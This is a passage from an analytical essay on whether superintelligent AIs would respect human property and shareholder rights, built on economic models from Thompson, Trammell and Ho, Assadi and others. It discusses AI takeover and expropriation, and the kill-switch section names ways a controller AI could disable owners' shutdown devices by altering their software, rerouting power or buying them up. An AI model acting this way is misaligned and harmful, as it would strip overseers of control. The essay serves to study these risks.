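Lermen asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI that can either keep the universe or hand it to humans, who would then give the AI orders and might one day replace it. He expects the AI to keep the universe. He adds that even an AI that formally respected property could find some legally binding way to get people to sign theirs away. That ability would undermine the self-enforcing rules that Kraakman and Black wrote for Russia, because a vote of independent shareholders can stop an inflated contract only if the shareholders can tell that it is inflated.

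Economists have long studied a milder version of the problem, in which a principal, such as an owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more and has different goals. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that this research gives little reason to expect more capable agents to take everything.

A simple example shows where his confidence comes from. A firm makes a profit of 100 with 90% probability if its AI manager works honestly, and with 50% probability if the manager diverts resources worth 10 to its own projects. The owners offer a bonus of *b* if the profit appears. Honesty pays for the AI if

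0.9 × *b* ≥ 0.5 × *b* + 10

so a bonus of 25 is enough. The owners then expect to keep 67.5, compared with 50 if they pay no bonus and put up with the diversion. If a cleverer AI can divert 30 without lowering the chance of a profit any further, the bonus would have to be 75. The owners would do better to pay nothing and keep their 50. In this example, greater ability makes an agent more expensive to motivate, but it never takes the owners below 50.

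The owners keep the 50 because the contract entitles them to the profit and somebody enforces it. If the AI could take the 100 when it appeared, no bonus the owners could afford would stop it. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) give as one of their main objections to applying principal-agent models to advanced AI that the models usually assume enforceable contracts. The models also usually assume that agents work for pay, rarely include an agent far more capable than the principal, and can give very different results when their assumptions change slightly. Carlier and Davidson conclude that this research neither supports nor refutes the fear that AIs will take control from humans.

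The theory probably transfers as long as courts can still discipline AI managers. After that, the useful models are those that begin by assuming there is no enforcer.

### Rival AIs and a single ruler

Alexander and Lermen both assume that a misaligned superintelligent AI would leave humans with nothing. Thompson (2025) disputes this in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*. He imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and needs zinc, which humans own, to make paperclips. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it.

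Thompson begins with a government that can still punish theft. It will do so only if it would lose less by punishing the theft than by tolerating it, so even then the AI can safely take small amounts. He then supposes that the government has lost its power and that several equally strong AIs each rule a territory. People robbed by one AI can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Each AI can therefore take everything once and earn less afterwards, or take a moderate amount every year and keep its population.

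Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything, *T* the moderate yearly amount, and *s* what it gets in each year after a full seizure. Let δ be the value the AI places today on 1 unit that it will receive next year. Moderation pays if

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the discounted income the AI loses by driving people away, and the right side is the extra amount it gets this year by taking everything.

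The same condition holds in Thompson's next case, in which one AI rules everywhere and people cannot leave. Here, seizure lowers the AI's later income because people who have lost everything produce only what they must. A patient AI therefore taxes them, as a secure dictator may prefer regular taxes to plunder. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax rate and fair procedures to encourage people to produce more, which would be a kind of investor protection that the controller offers to increase its own income.

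The outcome depends on *s*, which measures how well the AI does without willing human producers. In the table, a full seizure brings 100 and moderate taxation brings 60 a year.

| The AI's yearly income after a full seizure (*s*) | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 60 or more | None |

In the top row, human effort accounts for most of what the AI takes, and even a fairly impatient AI holds back. If machines can do the work instead, *s* rises to *T*, and beyond that point the AI's patience no longer protects anyone. Leaving people 40 a year makes sense for the AI only if their willing cooperation adds more than 40.

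Thompson expects people to keep contributing something useful because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than humans at producing zinc but better still at engineering, so it would gain by leaving the zinc to them. But people also use land and energy. Suppose a man produces 1 unit of zinc a day, while a machine running on the land and energy that support him would produce 3. An AI would trade with him for the 1 unit if it could not take his land, but if it could, it would get more by running the machine. The theory of comparative advantage assumes that each side keeps what it owns, which is in doubt here. Carvalho adds that people who compete with AIs may stop learning difficult skills, so their output could fall just when they need it as leverage.

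In his conclusion, Thompson considers an AI that needs no human inputs. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might do great harm through side effects such as pollution, and people might then pay it to stop. But an AI that needs nobody's labour may still want land, metal and electricity that people own. If it can take these, it is unclear what people could pay it with.

Shareholders are in a weaker position than Thompson's zinc producers, even while human labour still matters. If a miner leaves or works less, the AI has less zinc. If someone who owns shares in an automated mine leaves the country, the mine produces as much as before. She can sell the shares, but a buyer will pay only for the dividends he expects the AI to allow. Rival AIs would compete for her only if they wanted her savings. Owners therefore have some leverage while AI firms are still raising money, as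 railroads did from Morgan, but much less once the firms can finance themselves.

An AI's patience is also less certain than Thompson suggests. He argues that an AI with backups has no natural lifespan and will therefore care about the distant future. But an AI that expects its makers to replace it next year has as little reason to wait as a Russian oil tycoon who expected to lose his firm. Fast growth can also make an AI less patient. If it can double whatever it holds within a year, 1 unit now is worth 2 next year, so it should act as if δ were 0.5. That value is only just high enough in the table's top row and too low in the others.

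Thompson's last case removes the long-term relationship. The AI has one chance to take what people have, so they produce only enough to live on and offer to make more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the zinc it buys this way is worth 10 to it, and ignoring humans to spend its time elsewhere is worth 8. The AI pays in advance if a delivery later in the deal is worth at least 80% as much to it as an immediate one. Thompson takes the idea from the economist Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in west central Africa. This leverage works because the AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet. A share is a claim on a firm that already exists, so its owner has nothing similar to withhold.

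These results all concern how much an AI would leave people, which can be very little. Thompson accepts that the reasoning also applies to slavery, in which the AI would feed, educate and care for its workers as far as this raised their output. It would not have that reason to care for a human who lived on an index fund and did no work.

### Contracts with AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that, before AIs become that powerful, the law should let them own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. An AI without these rights cannot keep what it earns, and humans may switch it off at any time, so it has little to lose by attacking them. Humans who understand this have a reason to attack first. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

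Contracts between humans and AIs give both sides something to lose. Suppose an attack would bring an AI a one-time gain of 50, while trade would bring it 10 a year. If the AI values future gains nearly as much as present ones, trade is the better choice once it expects trade to last more than about five years. The two sides can start with small deals and move on to larger ones.

The 10 a year has to come from work that humans do more cheaply than the AI could. If human labour is worthless, the AI loses nothing by ending the trade, and it gets the 50 as well. Human courts could enforce the contracts at first, but an AI that the courts could no longer constrain would keep its promises only for the sake of later deals. The proposal therefore seems best suited to AIs that are too capable to suppress but not yet able to replace the people they trade with. *The case for AI property rights*, an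 essay with a similar proposal, also argues that AIs would need property as a convention among themselves, a reason that does not depend on human labour in the same way.

Shareholders would pay part of the cost of letting AIs own property, because those AIs may demand wages, which would come out of the firm's profits. Shareholders might still be better off if the alternative is losing everything, but the arrangement would protect them only as long as the AIs wanted something from them or from other people.

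### Owners who can switch off the machines

Trammell and Ho look for leverage in control over the capital that produces income. They rank ways of sharing that income after AI can do all human work by how much control each gives people. This table follows their ranking and adds a right-hand column showing whose cooperation each arrangement would need.

| Arrangement | What people control | Who has to cooperate |
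|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Nothing | The rich |
| Universal basic income | Votes for the government that pays it | The government |
| State investment fund | The same votes, plus the state's power as a shareholder | The government, the firms' controllers and the courts |
| Universal basic capital, in which everyone gets shares | Their own shares and shareholder votes | The firms' controllers and the courts |
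| The same, with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that stops or destroys machines | Anyone able to disable the device |

They prefer shares to a basic income partly because a shareholder can vote and receive dividends wherever the firm moves, without going through the state. The Russian cases suggest that this overstates the advantage of shares. A controller can stop paying dividends just as a government can stop paying a basic income, and shareholders then need a government to make him pay. Spreading shares across several countries would reduce the risk from any single government, but it would help less against one AI that dominated all of them.

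Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch as an extreme illustration and warn that destruction devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They compare switching off a machine to going on strike. Workers who no longer have labour to withhold could withhold capital instead, and unlike Thompson's zinc producers, they would not need to be useful. Using a switch also doesn't require a judge, so it is the only one of the three kinds of leverage that could work for a shareholder whose labour is worthless and who faces a captured court.

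Suppose a firm produces 100 a year and owes 30 of it to outside owners. A controller who pays them keeps 70. If he refuses, they try to switch off all the machines and succeed with probability *d*, so he expects to keep 100 × (1 − *d*). He therefore pays only if *d* is above 30%. A superintelligent controller would have a strong incentive to lower *d*. It could alter the switches' software, reroute the power, or persuade owners to give up their switches in exchange for a larger dividend. Trammell and Ho do not discuss an AI disabling the switches.

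The owners also have to act together. If each of a thousand owners can stop only a thousandth of the machines, an owner who acts alone is hardly worth the controller's attention. Someone would have to organise them, and the controller could deal with the organiser as Russian controllers dealt with large outside shareholders. Linking the switches so that a majority vote stops every machine would solve this problem but would also give the controller a single system to attack.

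Even perfect switches stop protecting outsiders if they cover only old machines. Suppose the firm grows fivefold by adding machines without switches. It now produces 500 and owes outsiders 150, but the outsiders can shut down only 100 of that production. The controller keeps 350 if he pays and 400 if he refuses, so he refuses. To protect a 30% claim, working switches must cover more than 30% of production at all times. Trammell and Ho urge people to use such options before they become politically impossible. The owners would also have to insist on switches in each new generation of machines, including those the AI designs.

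## Whether AIs would respect human shares to protect their own property

Kill switches protect owners only if the controller believes the owners would use them. Some writers think human owners could be safe without threatening anyone. On their view, AIs will own property too, and will leave human property alone because robbing one group of owners would make all the others less secure. If so, human shareholders would be protected even without human courts, and even if nobody wanted their labour.

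Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, gave an early version of this argument. Experts at a workshop he attended mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but he thought law mattered more. Someone who has to move to another country usually considers whether she can earn a living there, whether the shops sell things she wants, and whether thieves will leave her alone, rather than comparing surveys of people's values. A retiree no longer needs anyone to want her skills, but she still needs her savings to be safe. Hanson expects humans to be in the retiree's position once robots are vastly more capable. He thinks humans' "retirement income" would keep them comfortable if the robots used the same law with humans as among themselves.

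The argument depends on that condition. A British pensioner in Spain can rely on Spanish courts partly because Spaniards need those courts too, and they would lose far more than she owns if they wrecked the courts to rob her. Hanson's post does not explain why robots could not keep one law for themselves and another for humans.

### The fear of being next

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post that takes up Hanson's claim, describes how law could hold without human enforcers, even if AIs were not kind. It treats law as a commitment by a large majority to side with the victim of any robbery. An AI that wanted humans' property would have to win over most of the powerful AIs before any of them reported it, and each one it approached would risk punishment just for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeded, its members would have shown that a majority can loot a minority, and many of them could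 expect to be in the next minority.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi turns this idea into a proposal that the law let AIs earn wages and own shares, land and bonds. Assadi works for a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He means future AIs whose goals persist from one task to the next, not the chatbots of early 2026. Salib and Goldstein (2026) rely on repeated trade to keep the peace, but Assadi thinks his proposal would work even if humans did nothing but live on their investments.

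An AI with savings would have two reasons not to take human property. Other AIs might later take its own. Even if it was sure its savings were safe, it would find less to buy with them, because other AIs would work and invest less once they feared for their property. An AI without property would have neither reason, and Assadi fears that AIs with a shared grievance about owning nothing would unite against humans.

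Companies would have little reason to build AIs that kept all their earnings. Assadi suggests training AIs to hand over their wages willingly, or giving the company a legal claim to part of those wages. But a company that could reliably train AIs to hand over their wages could presumably also train them not to rob anyone, and then property rights would add little protection. Assadi replies that later generations of AIs may drift from the values of the first, and that humans will need the protection then.

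His main example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks other Americans hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. American households own well over $100 trillion, so seizing Alaska's property would add less than 1% to their wealth, and even a slight loss of confidence in property rights would cost them more. But Alaskans also work, vote and have relatives in other states, so we can't tell from this example how much of their safety comes from other Americans' fear of being next.

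As evidence that expropriation can do great economic damage, Assadi cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The civil war caused some of that damage, but much of the rest presumably occurred because the Bolsheviks were robbing the people who ran the factories and grew the crops. If AIs did that work, robbing human owners might do much less damage to the economy.

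Assadi also argues that respect for property is a convention rather than a human instinct that AIs would lack. Hunter-gatherers have little private property, and a skilled hunter who refuses to share his kills may face ridicule, ostracism or even murder. Large societies seem to adopt property because it is useful, and AIs could adopt it for the same reason. But the hunter-gatherers' sharing rule is also a stable convention, and it takes from some members of the group. AIs will probably need some rule about who owns what, but it need not cover humans. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Lermen accepts that many AIs might recognise one another's property, much as countries observe international law, but he doubts that they would have any interest in including humans.

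### Drawing the line at people who produce nothing

Filan's main objection is that AIs could take humans' property and have an obvious place to stop. Property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, so taking from a group that does neither discourages very little. AIs that still did useful work could watch humans lose everything without concluding that they were next. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* also warned that looting can look like a special case if a clear boundary separates the victims from everyone else.

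American history gives this objection some support. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on the land of the Cherokees, a Native American people. Georgia ignored the ruling, the federal government did not enforce it, and the state gave the land to white citizens by lottery. The winners accepted titles from the same government that had just taken the land from the Cherokees. Apparently they did not expect the state to take their land too, because they were not Cherokees.

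Assadi replied to Filan that usefulness is temporary. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, from least to most capable. The A AIs do useful work today, but better ones will eventually replace them, and they will then live on their savings as humans do. If they help make it acceptable to rob those who are no longer useful, they expose themselves to the same treatment. The B AIs face the same risk, since they can expect to be replaced later.

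Patel compares AIs to the working taxpayers who support retired people. He estimates that Americans who earn six figures pay roughly 20% of their income to the elderly, although very few would voluntarily give that much to a stranger. They pay because the alternatives, such as becoming an outlaw or emigrating, are worse. This explains why people obey a law that somebody enforces, but AIs that controlled the enforcers would need another reason to pay. Assadi suggests they might do so because they expect to live on savings themselves one day.

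His suggestion works only if sparing humans now makes an AI safer later. When the A AIs become obsolete, the B and C AIs will decide what happens to them, and they will presumably consider what they have to fear from their own successors. They will owe the A AIs nothing for having spared humans. Each generation has to believe that its own restraint will help restrain the next. If AIs could foresee a final generation that nothing would replace, that generation would have no reason to spare the others. The generation before it would then gain nothing by holding back, and the same would be true of every earlier generation, back to the present one.

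Filan suggested, as a remote possibility, that AIs will eventually reach a physical limit and stop improving. Assadi answered that fashions and ways of organising firms would keep changing, so even a perfectly efficient AI might fall out of demand. He also thinks that the threat of a strike might deter AIs that don't fear obsolescence. If they do 60% of the work and weaker AIs do 40%, robbing humans could lead the weaker ones to stop working or demand higher wages. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could then run copies of themselves on the strikers' computers, which makes conquest more tempting for them than it is for people. Assadi said the strikers could wreck the computers first, and the two agreed that nobody yet knows how well AIs could guard against that.

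Human behaviour gives reason to doubt that AIs would respect weaker parties' property to protect their own. On Assadi's reasoning, people who expect AIs to become far more capable than humans should treat weaker creatures well, to support a norm that might later protect them too. Yet Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi said that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian, but he also argued that animals do not observe the norm themselves and that most people have never thought about it, whereas AIs will know from the start that more capable AIs are coming.

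### Many AIs, gradual progress and imperfect coordination

Assadi names three arrangements that AIs might prefer to the present one: property for a single superintelligent AI, property for AIs with superhuman skill at coordinating, and property for all AIs but no humans. He does not claim that property would restrain every AI.

A single AI that surpassed the rest of the world would not need anyone's confidence. Assadi thinks this could happen if AI software began to improve itself at an accelerating rate. His estimate depends on *r*, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. He thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has exceeded 1 in recent years. But it would probably be lower during a rapid acceleration, because there would be no time to build many more chips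 and the AIs would have to produce all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of a runaway acceleration at 5–10%, a personal estimate based on data he calls extremely noisy.

He expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly. Each AI will know things it can't prove to the others, and none can be sure the others will keep a promise. They could show one another their code, but a neural network is hard to interpret even with full access to it. They could jointly build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it. AIs that solved these problems completely could act as a single agent, so they would have no use for property and no fear of being expropriated after humans were.

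Assadi compares AIs that are merely much better than humans at coordinating to Amazon, and humans to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. The man probably doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart, though it would face the police if it did. The comparison shows that very unequal parties can share a legal system, but not whether the stronger one would respect that system if it controlled the courts.

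Assadi's most plausible case of a stronger group rationally taking everything is Tasmania. Rising seas had separated the island from Australia about 12,000 years before Europeans colonised it in the early 1800s. By his account, the Tasmanians had lost most of their technology, had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with, and had never shared a legal system with them. Colonists killed many of the Tasmanians and moved the survivors to a penal settlement, where they gradually died out. He infers that humans will be safer if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside human institutions than if a powerful society of AIs suddenly encounters human society.

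Parts of that account are open to dispute. Assadi himself notes doubts about how much technology the Tasmanians had lost, and people of Tasmanian Aboriginal descent live on the island today. Negotiation was also possible. In the early 1830s George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colonial government, persuaded most of the remaining Tasmanians to leave their land, and many of them died on Flinders Island. Historians disagree about what he promised them, but the Tasmanians had no way to make the colonists keep to it. Human shareholders facing a captured court would have a similar problem.

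The presence of many AIs also creates a risk. Filan imagined that each AI has a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that others would have less reason to hold back once one had done so. If the chances are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 100 AIs will try it, and about a 92% chance with 500 AIs. Assadi hopes the others would police any AI that tried, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who moved onto Cherokee land. But each AI might prefer to leave the expense and danger of policing to the rest. Russia's richest owners also had reason to fear being expropriated next, but they did not build courts that would have protected them.

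### How much fear it takes

Neither Assadi nor Filan puts numbers on this trade-off, but a simple calculation shows why the size of the taking matters. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth and AIs own the rest. The AIs take a fraction *f* of what humans own, and the loss of trust then costs them a fraction *q* of everything they hold. Restraint pays if

(1 − *h* + *fh*) × (1 − *q*) < 1 − *h*

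which simplifies to

*q* > *fh* / (1 − *h* + *fh*)

If humans own 10 out of 100 and the AIs take all of it, the AIs' holdings rise from 90 to 100. This leaves them worse off only if the resulting loss of trust reduces the value of their holdings by more than 10%. If they take a tenth of what humans own, their holdings rise from 90 to 91, and a loss of about 1.1% is enough to cancel the gain.

| Humans' share of all wealth | Loss of trust that deters taking everything | Loss of trust that deters taking a tenth |
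|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |

In this calculation, the risk of seizure rises with the share of the economy that humans own, because AIs have more to gain by taking it. But while humans still own a large share, AIs may not yet be strong enough to take it.

Less fear is enough to deter a smaller taking, but a smaller taking probably also causes less fear. Suppose humans own 10%. If the AIs would lose 12% through reduced trust by taking all of it and 1.2% by taking a tenth, they will do neither. But if they would hardly notice humans losing a tenth, and *q* is only 0.5%, they gain by taking it. If they lose another 0.5% each time, they can gain from taking a tenth of what remains eight times, but would lose more than they gained from a ninth. After the eighth, humans have lost 57% of their property.

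The calculation treats the AIs as a single owner, which probably overstates their caution. AIs that robbed humans could keep what they took, while the loss of trust would hurt everyone. If a group with a third of the AIs' wealth took everything humans owned, its holdings would rise from 30 to 40. Unless other AIs punished the group, it would be deterred only if the loss of trust then cut the value of its holdings by more than 25%.

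An AI also has less to fear from having its property seized if it spends its money quickly. Assadi suggests that an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and buy them. If it bought them every year and saved nothing, a later seizure would take very little from it.

### Losses that stop short of seizure

Assadi accepts that a stronger group can gain by taking part of what a weaker one owns. President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the government could pressure them to sell the rest. Andrew Jackson later abandoned that approach and expelled the Cherokees. Assadi thinks the expulsion did the United States more harm than good, because tribes further west learned not to trust the government. When asked by Filan, he agreed that Jefferson's plan was also expropriation to some degree, and said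 it was economically rational, though not necessarily just. A partial taking can therefore be very large, and other owners' fear of being next may not prevent it.

He thinks a partial seizure of human property is much less likely if AIs have property rights. But AIs could reduce what humans own through rules that apply to everyone. Suppose a government taxes wages at 10% and dividends at 60%. An AI that works for a firm can take most of its income as wages, while a human who lives on dividends loses more than half of hers. An AI that plans to retire might object, but it would have years to get the tax changed or to move its savings into something else.

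Human voters may do something similar to rich humans. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander suggests that voters who oppose wealth taxes while the economy needs capitalism to grow may be less generous to immortal, unemployed plutocrats. He finds it "pretty likely" that taxes will eventually hold owners' returns below the economy's growth rate. If the economy grew by 30% a year and human owners earned 25% after tax, their share of all wealth would halve about every 18 years, even as their holdings grew. Alexander is writing about democratic governments, but AIs that could vote or persuade legislators might use the same taxes against human owners in general.

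Even the retirees in Patel's comparison can lose part of their income without widespread alarm about property. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67 in stages, in effect cutting monthly benefits by roughly 13%. It did so even though most of the workers affected expected to retire one day.

Firms could also dilute human shareholders by paying AIs in shares. If a firm issues 3% more shares to its AI employees each year, an outsider's stake shrinks to about 55% of its original size in 20 years. If the shares are fair pay for valuable work, the smaller stake could be worth more than the original. But the payments might instead slowly transfer the firm to its managers, and human shareholders could find it hard to tell the difference.

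Humans could lose most of their share of the economy even if nobody took anything from them. Britain's landed aristocracy was rich and politically powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but most of the new fortunes came from factories, railways and trade, and its relative position declined without a general confiscation of land. Index funds would only partly solve this, because they mostly buy large listed companies, and much of the growth may come from new firms that AIs start with their own savings. Suppose humans own all of an economy's wealth, worth 100. If that wealth grows to 1,000 and humans own 20% of the new 900, they have 280, nearly three times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 28%.

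Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property by earning higher wages and investing them. Humans could still live very well on what they had. But they would have fewer votes at shareholders' meetings and would have to bid against richer AIs for land and energy, whose supply economic growth cannot easily increase.

### Owning the same shares as AIs

Human shareholders would probably be safest if AIs owned shares in the same firms on the same terms. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against separate laws for humans and AIs, because a clear division would make it easier for AIs to unite against humans. The same reasoning counts against issuing different kinds of shares to humans and AIs.

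Suppose an AI controller owns 30 of a firm's 100 shares, other AIs own 60 and humans own 10. The firm makes a profit of 100, and the controller moves all of it to another company through an inflated contract. Of the 70 it takes from the other owners, 60 belongs to AIs, which may be able to spot the contract and challenge it. Humans would then benefit without having to understand the accounts.

The controller could get around this by privately paying the other AIs their 60. It would keep 40, instead of the 30 it would have received as a dividend, and only the humans would lose. Vanderbilt and Dart both settled privately. To protect the humans, the AI shareholders would have to turn down full payment because they expected that a later controller might leave them out just as easily.
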